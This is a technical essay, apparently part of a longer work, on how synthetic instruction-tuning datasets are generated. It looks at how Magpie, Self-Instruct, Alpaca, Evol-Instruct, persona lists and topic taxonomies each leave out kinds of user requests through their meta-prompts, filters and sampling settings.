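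If seeds were the main source of gaps, this data should have had few of them, and in some respects it did well. Xu and colleagues ran Self-Instruct with the same 8-billion-parameter teacher and trained a separate student on 100,000 items from each method. After adjusting for length, judges preferred the Magpie student's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 20.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the Self-Instruct student. They report that the Self-Instruct instructions mostly stayed within the patterns of their seeds, which fits the evidence of imitation from *Unnatural Instructions*. The two methods also produce answers differently, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

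The Magpie data had its own strong slant. When Llama 3 sorted the requests generated by the 70-billion-parameter model, more than half were "information seeking", followed by creative writing, requests for advice, planning and mathematics. Reasoning tasks were scarce, and Xu and colleagues blame this for the student model's weakness at reasoning. A student trained on 300,000 filtered items scored 47.9 on GSM8K, while Meta's chat version of the same model scored 71.7. Adding 150,000 items on mathematics, code and reasoning raised the student's score to 63.1, which supports their explanation.

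Measures of diversity did not reveal this gap. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025) scores datasets by the average difference in meaning between pairs of instructions. Magpie scored 0.92, almost the same as the real requests in WildChat (0.93) and higher than Evol-Instruct (0.88). Xu and colleagues also mapped the instructions, found that Magpie's surrounded those of Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, another synthetic dataset, and took this as a sign of broad coverage. But a few reasoning problems are enough to make a region of such a map look occupied, even if a student model needs many more.

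Dangerous situations were rarer still. An automatic safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data, and most of that was specialised advice, such as medical or legal guidance. In the 70-billion-parameter model's data, 0.004% of items fell under suicide and self-harm and 0.001% under violent crime. At those rates, a training set of 300,000 would contain about twelve items on suicide and self-harm and three on violent crime. The classifier looks for unsafe content, so it may have missed conversations in which a troubled user received a good answer. A student model needs examples of how to respond when a user brings up these subjects, even though a developer might see their rarity as a sign of clean data. The Magpie student refused 80% of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), against 93% for Meta's model, which had far more training of several kinds.

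Each basic Magpie conversation was also limited to one request and one answer. To get a second request, Xu and colleagues had to add the user's marker again after the answer, and the smaller model sometimes failed to write as the user.

Xu and colleagues suggest that this mix arises because a chat model retains an implicit memory of the instructions in its own training. If so, Magpie does have seeds, namely the more than ten million unpublished examples that Meta used to train Llama 3 for chat. The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models produced a largely similar mix of tasks, as one would expect if they had learned from similar data. A developer who switches from Self-Instruct to Magpie is no longer limited by 175 public tasks but by millions of examples that outsiders can't inspect, so the resulting gaps are more likely to be blind spots.

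Sampling less predictable tokens made the Magpie instructions more varied and slightly worse, but it gave no control over which subjects appeared. Xu and colleagues controlled the subject by adding a few sentences of direction. To produce the extra mathematics problems, they put a short description of a mathematics assistant before the marker for the user's turn, and Llama 3 began writing mathematics questions. The model could already write such questions but seldom did so without the description.

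## What the meta-prompt and filters rule out

A few sentences of direction were enough to make Llama 3 write mathematics questions. Most pipelines give the teacher model more direction than that, including prohibitions, and then delete part of what it writes. Designers usually have a sensible reason for each rule, but many rules also remove requests that nobody meant to exclude. Checking a few ordinary requests against a rule is enough to find these side effects.

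### Eighteen forbidden words

Wang and colleagues give only three examples of the words that Self-Instruct's filter bans. The Stanford Alpaca code repository contains a full list of 18 entries: "image", "graph", "picture", "file" and "map", each also in the plural, plus "draw", "plot", "go to", "video", "audio", "music", "flowchart" and "diagram". The program deletes any item whose instruction contains one of these entries as a whole word.

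It is reasonable to leave pictures and sound out of the data for a text-only student model, although users will still ask for them and the student then has to explain that it can't help. But the list also deletes these requests, all of which a text-only model could answer:

- "Summarise the plot of *Hamlet*."
- "How do I file a complaint about my landlord?"
- "Suggest some music for my father's funeral."
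- "Should I go to hospital if my chest hurts?"

"Describe this photo" gets through because "photo" isn't on the list. The program also doesn't search the input, so the chest pain question can survive if the teacher writes "Answer the question" as the instruction and puts the question in the input. The list makes such situations much rarer but not impossible.

Alpaca's log doesn't show how much the list removed. The program reports how many instructions it "generated" and "kept", but it counts the "generated" ones after applying the list, and it saves only accepted instructions. It also continues until the dataset reaches its target size, so other kinds of request replace the deleted ones.

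The same code deletes instructions of three words or fewer, such as "Is this cancer?", and those of more than 150 words. It also deletes any instruction that begins with "Write a program", but not one that begins with "Write a Python program". According to a comment in the code, the teacher kept adding "Write a program" to other tasks, which left it unclear whether the answer should be a program or its result. A rule meant to remove non-English instructions checks only whether the first character belongs to the basic English character set. It deletes everything in Russian or Arabic, and Spanish questions that open with an inverted question mark, but keeps most Spanish commands.

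The settings that end a request can also exclude data. Self-Instruct stops the teacher at the first blank line, so its generated instructions can't include any with several paragraphs separated by blank lines. Alpaca's program stops the teacher at "20.", which is supposed to mark the twentieth task. An answer ending "in 2020." would also trigger the stop, and the program would keep that answer with the year cut to "20" and lose the remaining tasks in the request.

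### Alpaca's nine requirements

Self-Instruct's meta-prompt requests "a series of tasks" and sets no restrictions. Alpaca's meta-prompt requests 20 tasks and lists nine requirements. Three require variety in verbs, phrasing and types of task, one allows instructions without an input, and the other five exclude certain situations.

| Requirement | Situations it removes |
|---|---|
| A language model must be able to do the task, so no pictures, sound, alarms or reminders | Requests that the student should decline because it lacks the means |
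| Write in English | Users of every other language |
| Use one or two sentences, as a command or a question | People who explain a complicated problem, or describe one without asking anything |
| Give realistic input, ideally no more than 100 words | Contracts, reports and long programs, and messages where the user forgot to paste the text |
| Keep the answer under 100 words | Essays, longer programs and detailed advice |

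The meta-prompt justifies only the first of these, on the grounds that the assistant can't perform actions. That was true of models in 2023, but AI agents can now set reminders, so a developer who trains one on Alpaca's data inherits a gap that didn't matter for the original student model. The length limits were probably meant to save money, since OpenAI charged by the token.

A teacher model may not follow the meta-prompt, so these requirements make a situation less likely to appear but don't rule it out. The code restricts the format more strictly because, like Self-Instruct, it allows only one instruction, one input and one output per example. The frightened parent's conversation in Polish doesn't fit that format because it runs over several messages, and it also breaks the rules on language and length.

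These omissions hardly affected Alpaca's first evaluation. In a blind comparison, Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca beat its teacher model 90 times and lost 89. The result surprised them, and they warned that the test might be limited in scale and diversity.

### Sampling settings

The teacher's sampling settings also limit what it can write. Self-Instruct used a top-p of 0.5, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up half of the probability, and a temperature of 0.7. A temperature of 0.7 raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to add up to 1. A token that was 100 times less likely than the most likely one becomes about 720 times less likely.

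Suppose that, after this adjustment, a new task begins with "Write" 30% of the time, "Give" 15%, "Find" 10% and "Why" 2%. The first three words total 55%, so top-p removes every other first word, including "Why". The teacher may still describe the same situation in a task that starts differently, but top-p filters each later word in the same way.

Alpaca used 1.0 for both settings, which leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged. It also changed the teacher and the meta-prompt, and showed the teacher three examples instead of eight, so we can't attribute all the differences between the two datasets to the 1.0 settings.

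### "Safe and respectful" questions

Alpaca's exclusions mostly follow from what a language model can do. LAB, the taxonomy method of Sudalairaj and colleagues, also excludes content that might be harmful. Under its printed meta-prompt, the teacher model must generate only "safe and respectful content" and nothing harmful, abusive or offensive. That rule is sensible for answers, but this prompt is used only to generate questions, so the rule excludes imagined users who want to hurt someone or who swear at the assistant.

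The prompt also requires proper grammar, clear questions and factual accuracy. These rules make the text cleaner but discourage misspelt messages, vague complaints and questions based on a mistake, such as "How many antibiotics should I take to cure my flu?"

The teacher then evaluates its own questions and discards those that are off topic, potentially harmful or beyond what a language model can answer. Sudalairaj and colleagues say this lets only high-quality, appropriate questions through, but it also removes questions like "Which share will rise most next week?", which a good assistant would answer by saying that nobody knows.

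The teacher then grades each answer from 1 to 3. Unsafe, wrong or irrelevant answers get 1, correct but brief ones get 2, and comprehensive ones that show expert knowledge get 3. An answer of "I don't know" can hardly earn a 3, even when it is the best answer.

Adding a leaf for dangerous requests to the taxonomy, with one to three examples of how to decline them, would not fill the gap by itself. The same meta-prompt would instruct the teacher not to write such requests, and the evaluation step would discard any it wrote. To train the student to decline them, a developer would have to change both the meta-prompt and the evaluation step for that leaf, or take the examples from another dataset.

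### How Evol-Instruct rewrites a request

Evol-Instruct, the method of *WizardLM*, starts with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and so begins with the gaps left by Alpaca's rules. Its teacher is gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each of four rounds, the teacher rewrites every instruction once and answers the new version. The program chooses one of six operators for each rewrite, with equal probability. Five of them make the instruction harder:

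- "Add constraints" adds a requirement.
- "Deepening" makes the question broader or more searching.
- "Concretizing" replaces general concepts with specific ones.
- "Increase reasoning steps" turns a simple question into one that asks for several steps of reasoning.
- "Complicate input" adds material in a format such as a database table or computer code.

The sixth is the breadth operator, which uses the old instruction as inspiration for a new one.

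The prompts for writing harder versions of a request specify that the new version be "a bit harder" for well-known AI systems, and most let it add only 10 to 20 words. *WizardLM* explains that too many extremely complex instructions would harm the student model's ability to generalise. The new version must also be reasonable and understandable to people, which discourages confused or garbled messages.

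Here is an invented example of one instruction going through the four rounds:

1. The original is "What is ibuprofen used for?" Concretizing turns it into "What is ibuprofen used for in adults with rheumatoid arthritis, and how soon does it relieve stiff joints?"
2. Adding constraints appends "Answer in a table with no more than four rows, and include one common side effect."
3. The breadth operator replaces it with "How does colchicine relieve an attack of gout, and how soon does it work? Answer in a table with no more than four rows."
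4. Complicating the input adds a JSON record (a common data format) of three patients' doses and asks which patient should feel relief first.

All five versions go into the dataset. The request is now much harder and concerns a rarer drug, but it is still a calm, well-written question about medicines. None of the operators introduces a different kind of user, another language, a second message or higher stakes.

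### Rarer topics in the same domain

The chance that an instruction goes through at least one breadth step in four rounds is 1 − (5/6)^4, or about 52%. The share of instructions with a breadth step in their history is lower in the finished dataset, which also contains the original instructions and the output of earlier rounds. If no rewrite fails, that share is 0% for the originals and 17%, 31%, 42% and 52% for the four rounds, an average of 28%.

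*WizardLM* presents this operator as a way to improve topic and skill coverage. Its prompt specifies a new instruction in the "same domain" that is "even more rare", with similar length and difficulty. The operator may well reach neglected topics, such as colchicine in the example. But if the teacher follows the prompt, each instruction has one successor in its own domain in every round, so a domain that makes up 3% of Alpaca still makes up 3% after four rounds, and a domain with no instructions still has none.

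Complicating the input probably changes the mix of domains a little and may shift it towards programming. The worked examples for this step use XML, SQL, Python, HTML, shell commands and JSON, and they read like questions from a programming forum. An instruction has the same 52% chance of going through this step at least once. *WizardLM* doesn't report the mix of domains before and after, but it maps the instructions and finds them more dispersed than those in Alpaca or in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared online. This suggests that the instructions are diverse, but it doesn't show whether any domains are missing.

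Later methods use more operators but often keep the restriction. *Evolutionary Contrastive Distillation for Language Model Alignment* (Katz-Samuels, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines 22 types of change, grouped under content, style, format, reasoning and breadth. One example changes a request for three sports by requiring the list to be in alphabetical order. The style changes control the tone of the answer, not the mood of the person asking. The breadth changes must still match the original's domain, length and complexity.

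### The rule about "sorry"

After each rewrite, Evol-Instruct checks for four kinds of failure.

- The teacher judges that the new instruction has the same constraints, depth and breadth as the old one. This prevents empty rewrites, but it also discards the same request in another user's words.
- The answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which *WizardLM* takes as a sign that the model struggled.
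- The answer contains only punctuation and stop words, which are very common words such as "the". Many stop-word lists include "no", so a correct answer of "No." could fail.
- The new instruction copies phrases such as "given prompt" from the meta-prompt.

The rule about "sorry" removes short refusals and short admissions of ignorance, including correct ones. It also removes short replies that express sympathy or contain an apology the user asked for. For example, it would probably remove a two-line apology to a customer, or a 50-word reply in which the model says it is sorry to hear that a toddler has swallowed ibuprofen tablets and tells the parent to call a poison centre immediately.

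The same filter lets some bad answers through. *WizardLM* prints a long reply from Alpaca to a request for a C++ program. The reply begins with the claim that an AI language model cannot write code, but the filter would have kept it because it doesn't contain "sorry".

The filter's four rules together probably removed few rewrites. Four rounds on 52,000 instructions produce at most 208,000 rewrites, or 260,000 instructions including the originals, and *WizardLM* reports 250,000. If that figure counts each accepted instruction once, the filter removed about 10,000 rewrites, or 5%. One likely reason is that Alpaca's meta-prompt had already excluded tasks that a language model couldn't do, so few rewrites called for an apology. But removing even a few hundred rewrites could matter if they included most of the dataset's good refusals.

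### Testing the wording of a meta-prompt

A few experiments compare meta-prompts using the same teacher. They measure the student's benchmark performance, so they provide good evidence that wording matters but little evidence about which situations a prompt leaves out.

In *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) introduced AgoraBench, a standard set of tests for teacher models. They spent more than two hours refining each of its main meta-prompts by trial and error. For comparison, one co-author wrote alternatives in under ten minutes each, and another wrote versions that required JSON output. Three teachers used each kind of prompt to write new instructions or improve existing ones, producing datasets of 10,000 items each in mathematics, code or general instruction following. Kim and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset.

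They scored each student by the share of a performance gap it closed. Zero is the score of the untrained base model, and 100 is the score of Meta's own chat version. These are the averages for writing new instructions:

| Teacher | Refined prompt | Prompt written in under 10 minutes | JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 22.3 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.9 | 19.9 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.8 | 16.3 | 14.2 |

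When the tests on improving existing instructions are included, the refined prompts scored an average of 3.97 points higher than the quick ones and 4.45 points higher than the JSON ones. Kim and colleagues connect the JSON result with earlier findings that structured formats make models perform worse. However, for new instructions, almost all of the loss with JSON came from code, where the average score fell from 52.1 to 28.5. Mathematics fell by one point, and general instruction following barely changed. JSON may be poorly suited to code because quotation marks and line breaks have to be escaped. A different co-author also wrote the JSON prompts, so they may differ in more than format.

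Kim and colleagues measure diversity when they compare teachers, but they report only the students' scores when they compare these prompts. We therefore can't tell whether the better prompts covered more situations or only produced clearer questions or better answers about the same subjects.

*Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Xu et al., 2024) uses a model to redesign the prompt for evolving instructions. One model rewrites a small batch of instructions with the current prompt. A second model, GPT-4, lists what went wrong and proposes five revised prompts. The program tests these on 50 other instructions and keeps the prompt with the lowest failure rate. It repeats the whole cycle for up to ten steps, then uses the winning prompt on the full dataset.

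They compared the result with hand-written Evol-Instruct prompts, using the same starting data and rewriting model. The smaller students solved 56.9% of GSM8K problems with the original data, 63.2% with the hand-written prompts and 70.7% with the automatic ones. The corresponding HumanEval scores were 57.9%, 61.6% and 65.9%. On MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, they were 6.88, 6.80 and 7.51. The hand-written prompts did better on AlpacaEval, another test of general instruction following, with 86.7% against 84.4%.

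Redesigning the prompt clearly helped in mathematics and code. To check variety, Zeng and colleagues had a model tag 100 instructions by subject and intention. The number of different tags per instruction was 2.16 for Alpaca, 3.15 after hand-written evolution and 3.19 after automatic evolution. These diversity scores come from a small sample and don't show which kinds of request were missing.

The automatic search may even widen one gap, because choosing prompts for their low failure rate favours those that seldom produce situations where an assistant should ask a question. Its rules count a rewrite as a failure if the answer begins with "Sure" and ends with a question mark, or contains "please provide". In one example, the rewritten instruction was to fetch recent American technology news through an API (a connection to another program). The model reasonably asked which news service to use,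 and the rules counted this as a failure. In another, an instruction to classify some objects had lost its list of objects, so the model asked for them. That rewrite was defective, but real users also forget to paste in material they refer to.

The effect of a prompt also depends on the teacher model. Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, ran Evol-Instruct with small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, and used one separate model to write all the answers. Instructions from the smaller teachers usually produced better students. For example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.1% on GSM8K when trained on the small Llama teacher's data and 64.2% when trained on the large one's, but on HumanEval it scored 48.8% with the small teacher's data and 51.2% with the large one's.

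Hui and colleagues found that larger models assigned more probability to their most likely next token, and they argue that this makes the models' output less varied. If so, a low top-p would restrict a larger teacher more than a smaller one. When the most likely token has more than half of the probability, a top-p of 0.5 excludes every other token.

More rounds of rewriting didn't always help. By the third round, a judge model rated nearly 70% of the small Llama teacher's rewrites of Alpaca as "very hard", and the student's scores for instruction following and code dropped. Five of Evol-Instruct's six operators make a request harder and the sixth keeps its difficulty about the same, so the method adds no new easy requests.

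## Lists of imagined users

Unlike Evol-Instruct, which can change the subject of a request or make it harder, persona prompting changes who is asking. A developer sends the teacher model the same meta-prompt many times, each time with a different persona, hoping that different people will ask for different things. In an example from Ge and colleagues, the persona of a removal driver produces a request for instructions on getting a grand piano out of a third-floor flat, while the same meta-prompt with a musician's persona produces a question about audio filters.

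Personas are attractive because they can produce data at scale. Without random sampling, a model gives one output for each prompt, so a billion different items need a billion different prompts. Ge and colleagues argue that there are too few seed tasks to supply that many prompts and that nobody can write a complete list of topics, whereas personas are easy to multiply.

### From web pages to a billion personas

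Ge and colleagues built their collection, Persona Hub, by showing a language model web texts from RedPajama v2, a large public dataset, and having it describe someone likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. For a clinical guideline on injections for children, the model described "a pediatric nurse" who gives the injections and keeps the children safe and comfortable.

This step can miss people who leave little trace on the web, and Ge and colleagues give children, beggars and behind-the-scenes film crew as examples. They therefore had the model name people who have a close relationship with each persona, and repeated this for six rounds. Starting from the nurse, the model names a chronically ill child, a colleague and a medical supplier. Finally, they removed near copies, first by overlap in wording and then by similarity in meaning, which left 1,015,863,523 personas.

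The teacher model receives one persona and writes an instruction that such a person might give an assistant. A longer version of the meta-prompt adds real requests from WildChat, each paired with a persona that a model inferred from it. Ge and colleagues say this makes the generated instructions more like real users' requests.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used about 250,000 personas in *Tülu 3*, a training recipe with public data and code. Their meta-prompts fix the type of task, such as a mathematics problem, a programming problem or an instruction with checkable constraints, so a persona can change what a problem is about but can't introduce a new type of task. Harmful requests and multilingual data come from separate datasets. The evidence that personas helped is mixed. Lambert and colleagues write that leaving out the persona data lowered the GSM8K score, but their table shows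 a slight rise.

### A new surface or a new situation

Ge and colleagues gave the teacher model the persona of a linguist interested in social interaction and had it write a geometry problem. In the problem, eight people at a discussion of sociolinguistics are spaced evenly around a table ten feet across, and the task is to find the distance between neighbours along the edge. With a gardener as the persona, the problem might be about eight rose bushes around a ten-foot pond. The answer to both is 10π/8, or about 3.9 feet, so the student model is trained on the same calculation with different nouns.

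Now suppose that two personas with sore knees produce these requests:

- "I'm training for a marathon. Can I take ibuprofen for my sore knees?"
- "I'm on warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my sore knees?"

Taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause serious bleeding, so the person on warfarin needs a warning. Here the persona changes the stakes and the right answer.

Comparing wording gives the wrong result for both pairs of examples. The ibuprofen questions have a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.75, so Self-Instruct's filter would reject whichever came later. The table and pond examples could easily both pass.

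Some personas also add subjects that other users would seldom raise. For *FSPO*, a method for adapting answers to individual users, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write "global" questions that anyone might ask and "specific" questions tied to a trait. Their examples of specific questions are an elderly person asking about retirement and a woman asking about breast cancer screening. A persona that produces only global questions probably adds little to coverage.

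### From varied personas to varied requests

A long list of personas gives wide coverage only if the personas vary in ways that matter, the teacher model uses their details, and the resulting requests differ in kind.

The size of a list is a poor measure of how much its personas vary. Persona Hub's similarity threshold of 0.9 removes only very close matches. Its descriptions are usually one or two sentences long and, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, lack details such as family background and life experience. Newer lists are larger and more detailed. *MatrAIx* (2026) presents 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every living person, with 1,290 attributes. But even if each attribute had only two possible values, 8.3 billion records could cover every combination of at most 32 attributes.

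Ge and colleagues tested whether the teacher responds to the persona. With random sampling turned off, they had the teacher write a mathematics problem for each persona in 100 pairs at each of three levels of similarity. More similar personas tended to produce more similar problems, so the teacher was using the descriptions. Even when two personas had a similarity of 0.9, the similarity between their problems was mostly only 0.6 to 0.75. They take this as a sign that the data will stay diverse at a scale of a billion. It could also mean that small changes in a prompt's wording are enough to produce a different problem, whoever the persona is. Comparing problems written for two paraphrases of the same persona would have helped to separate these explanations.

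The problems became more alike when the prompt also required them to be about finance and probability, because a narrow meta-prompt leaves less for the persona to change.

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, examined how much the detail in a persona matters. They took 100 creative-writing tasks and 100 personas from Persona Hub and had models answer the tasks as each persona. They then repeated the experiment with each persona cut to its first clause, so that a PR manager with expertise in press releases for influencers became "a PR manager".

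One of their measures is the compression ratio, which shows how far a program can shrink a text by exploiting repetition. A lower ratio means more varied text. For DeepSeek-V3, a model with 685 billion parameters, the ratio was 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with a short persona and 2.27 with a detailed one. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 2.77 to 2.71 with either kind of persona, but the model repeated long phrases across answers more often than without one. Telling Llama to keep its answers about as short as human ones, with no persona, lowered the ratio to 2.57.

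Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas make wording more varied only with larger models, and that extra detail in the persona adds little. They measured only wording, except in one small check, which found that answers from short and detailed personas were similar in meaning. They also studied answers, whereas Persona Hub is mainly used to write requests.

Singh and colleagues found that detail had a large effect in a different task, in which GPT-4o chose between two answers on behalf of a persona. With sparse personas, its choices were nearly random, with an entropy of 0.64 (0.69 is completely random). When they added the information needed to settle such choices, the entropy fell to 0.13. The two results are compatible, because Kambhatla and colleagues paired personas with tasks at random, and a specialism in press releases has no obvious bearing on most stories or poems. Detail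 probably matters when it is relevant to the request, as taking warfarin is to a question about ibuprofen.

There is less evidence on whether the requests differ in kind. Kambhatla and colleagues compared persona-based instructions with two sets written by people, Dolly and No Robots, using five measures of variety that mostly concern wording. The persona-based sets were less varied on all five. Compression ratios, which rise with repetition, were 2.84 for Persona Hub and 3.20 for Tülu 3, against 2.58 for Dolly and 2.47 for No Robots. Some of Tülu 3's repetition is expected, because its instructions have to include checkable constraints.

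Persona Hub's best-known success is in mathematics. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1.09 million problems, each for a different persona, and trained Qwen2-7B on nearly all of them. The trained model solved 64.9% of the competition problems in MATH, compared with 49.6% for the developer's own chat version. Two experts checked 200 of the harder generated problems and found only seven invalid. So the method can produce a great deal of useful mathematics. But the experiment doesn't show what the personas contributed, because it didn't include a model trained on a million problems written without them. A mathematics test also can't show whether a dataset covers other kinds of request.

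### Matching a population

The mix of personas in Persona Hub depends on what people publish on the web. A developer can instead make the list resemble a real population. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a procedure in which a program draws a basic profile from census data, with age, education, occupation and income combined at realistic rates, and a language model fills in the rest. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, which Greco and colleagues describe, also uses census and administrative statistics. Its developers have used the American edition to produce general chat and safety data.

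Basing the list on population statistics has several advantages. A developer can compare the list with official figures, so a shortage of farmers or of people over 80 is easy to find. The statistics also counteract a model's tendency to produce stereotypes when asked only for "diverse personas". If the aim is to serve most users well, realistic proportions also help by concentrating the data on the most common kinds of users.

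Local statistics may help too. Greco and colleagues report that the Japanese company NTT DATA used the Japanese edition to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and that training on these raised a model's accuracy from 15.3% to 79.3%. But the figures don't separate the effect of the personas from that of having 300 times as many examples.

A population-matched list has two weaknesses. According to *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), real datasets are too fragmented to reconstruct whole people from. A census may record someone's age and job but not their temper or fears, so a model has to invent those. The other weakness is that a random sample of 1,000 personas will usually miss a group that makes up one in 10,000 of the population.

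### Spanning the possible traits

Paglieri and colleagues aim to include the full range of traits and opinions, including rare ones. They produce a program rather than a fixed list. This program, a Persona Generator, writes a new set of personas for any setting a developer describes, such as customers of food delivery apps in London.

In the program's first stage, a language model outlines all the personas in sequence, giving each a rough position on two or three scales, called axes. For elderly residents of a Japanese village in 2010, the axes are community cohesion, use of technology and adherence to tradition. Outlining the personas together lets the model place some at the extremes and others in between. In the second stage, the model expands each outline separately into a full description, which is faster.

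Paglieri and colleagues developed the final program from three simple versions using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits code and keeps the versions that score best. Some of the editing prompts contain suggestions to include extreme positions or people with internal contradictions. The search ran for 500 iterations, with ten groups of programs evolving mostly separately.

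To be scored, a program wrote 25 personas for each of a set of questionnaires. Gemma 3, an open Google model, answered the questions as each persona, and the average answers gave that persona a position on the axes. Coverage is the share of randomly chosen positions that lie close to at least one persona. "Close" means within a radius at which an evenly spread set of the same size would cover at least 99% of positions. Five other scores reward spread in different ways, for example by penalising large empty areas.

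They then tested the best program on ten questionnaires that the search had not used. They also compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people's answers to the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test. The table shows coverage in each test.

| Method | New questionnaires, 25 personas | New questionnaires, 100 personas | Real personality answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Persona Generator | 82% | 59% | 62.9% |
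| Starting program improved by Claude Opus 4.6 | 65% | 52% | 54.1% |
| Nemotron-Personas | 73% | 31% | 51.5% |
| Concordia, which invents formative memories | 49% | 42% | 44.0% |
| A name only | 44% | 23% | 28.1% |

The evolved program came first in every column. (The columns for 25 and 100 personas aren't directly comparable, because the radius shrinks as the set grows.) Its personas also matched the proportions of the real personality answers better than the census-based ones did, and 98% of them fell within the range of real people. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that a model's personas can't resemble a population until something overcomes the model's tendency to give agreeable, stereotypical answers. This is a serious argument against relying on census data alone, since a list can have the right ages and jobs while everyone on it has much the same personality.

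The size of the advantage is less certain, for three reasons.

- The evolved program knows the axes before it writes, while the Nemotron personas are a random sample from a fixed dataset. Some evolved personas even state their own scores. One, a former electrician, has an "AGI Threat Appraisal" of 0.91, and threat appraisal is one of the axes in the questionnaire about AI and jobs. The test then partly measures whether Gemma's answers agree with a number in its prompt.
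- The Nemotron figures for 100 personas look odd. The average distance between personas should stay about the same in a larger random sample, but it fell from 2.56 to 0.90.
- The Big Five Inventory was one of four examples that Paglieri and colleagues used to generate their questionnaires, so it was a familiar kind of test.

Personas that give varied answers to a questionnaire may not make varied requests. Paglieri and colleagues took a first step towards testing this by having personas argue after a car crash. Personas from the other methods stayed polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, whereas some of the evolved personas got angry and insulted each other. This is useful because assistants have to deal with angry users. But the experiments measured questionnaire answers, jokes and arguments, not instruction data or the student models trained on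 it, so it is still only a reasonable guess that these personas would cover more real requests. A model also proposes the axes, so a trait it leaves out may never vary.

For training data, a list that spans the range of users is the better starting point, because reweighting can't add people who are missing from the list. Census data is still useful for setting the weights and checking the list.

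### Who is missing from the lists

**Age and poverty.** Ge and colleagues' second step reaches children and beggars only through other personas. The child is derived from a nurse, and so is a patient, and the beggar is derived from a shelter worker. This step is less likely to produce a child who wants help with a school play or a beggar with a question about football. Some developers leave children out altogether. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which trains assistants on simulated users, samples from Nemotron's American edition and excludes everyone under 18.

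**Country and language.** The American edition represents one country by design. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from posts on the social network Bluesky and reports that they match a population's opinions more closely, but it excludes posts that aren't in English. Adding a Polish persona to a list might not fill a gap in Polish-language data, because the teacher may write that user's request in English unless the meta-prompt specifies the language.

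A list of personas can include disabled people and still represent them badly. Kambhatla and colleagues cite several studies in which persona prompting flattened identities or produced stereotypes. If that happens in synthetic instruction data, the instructions generated for a wheelchair user will be about ramps and seldom about tax, and counting the personas will not reveal the gap.

**Intent.** Most personas describe who someone is, but not what they want at the moment. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), which presents a list of a million imagined buyers, says that the persona collections used for training data have no field for intent. The paper is about shopping, but the omission matters more for harmful aims. Ge and colleagues' printed prompts for writing instructions don't mention the user's aims, so a nurse persona is likely to yield a nurse's ordinary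 questions, and seldom one about how to hide a medication error or harm a patient. Tülu 3's training data includes harmful requests, but they come from other datasets, so they aren't paired with the wide range of people on the persona list.

Lists of imagined users also tend to miss emergencies. A parent whose toddler has swallowed ibuprofen is an ordinary parent on every other day, so the persona "a parent of a toddler" will mostly produce questions about sleep and meals. To get questions about the emergency reliably, a developer has to put it in the prompt.

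## Topic trees and their missing branches

A developer who wants questions about poisoned toddlers can add that topic as a leaf in a taxonomy and have the teacher model write questions for each leaf in turn. Rare subjects with a leaf then get as much coverage as popular ones. This gives the developer much more control than a pool of seed tasks or a list of personas. But a subject missing from the tree will hardly ever appear in the data.

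### LAB: one leaf at a time

Sudalairaj and colleagues organised LAB's tree by hand into three main branches:

- Knowledge divides first by type of document, such as textbooks and technical manuals, and then by subject, such as finance or statistics. Each subject has a collection of documents and some sample questions and answers.
- Foundational skills are mathematics, coding, language and reasoning. LAB takes the data for these from existing public datasets.
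- Compositional skills are tasks that need both knowledge and foundational skills, such as writing an email that tells a company's staff how the last quarter went.

To add a task, a curator creates a leaf and attaches one to three examples. The teacher model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, receives the task's name and an example from its leaf, then writes a set of questions about that task alone. Sudalairaj and colleagues write that the teacher is "guaranteed" to generate data for each task because this focus replaces a random draw. The guarantee applies, at most, to tasks that have a leaf and get past LAB's rules against harmful content.

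For the knowledge leaves, the teacher also receives passages from the documents and later checks its answers against them. It can therefore write about subjects its training didn't cover. But LAB uses only documents with permissive licences, so a subject whose best books are all under copyright may be covered poorly or left out of the tree.

The run produced 1.2 million samples, split almost evenly between knowledge and skills. One of the two student models, Merlinite-7B, scored 7.66 out of ten on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for the best rival built on the same base model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 64.9% to the rival's 61.1%. The other student, Labradorite-13B, barely beat WizardLM on MT-Bench (7.23 to 7.20) and did worse on GSM8K (40.1% to 43.8%).

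We can't tell from these results how much the taxonomy contributed, because LAB changed several other things. It added the public datasets and trained the students in phases, from short knowledge answers to long ones and then to skills, repeating earlier data so that they wouldn't forget it. It also used MMLU and MT-Bench to choose which version of each student to keep, then reported results on the same two tests. The models it was compared with had different teachers and training. A fair test of the taxonomy would keep LAB's teacher, training and number of samples but draw the examples at random, and Sudalairaj and colleagues don't report one.

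### GLAN: from disciplines to homework

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, modelled their tree on the education system. Their method, GLAN, needs no seed tasks and works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists the fields of human knowledge and skill and divides them into disciplines. Human annotators vote on which entries to keep. This left 126 disciplines, from astronomy to the wood industry.
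2. GPT-4 lists the subjects that a student of each discipline should learn. After ten requests per discipline, the lists averaged 100 to 200 subjects.
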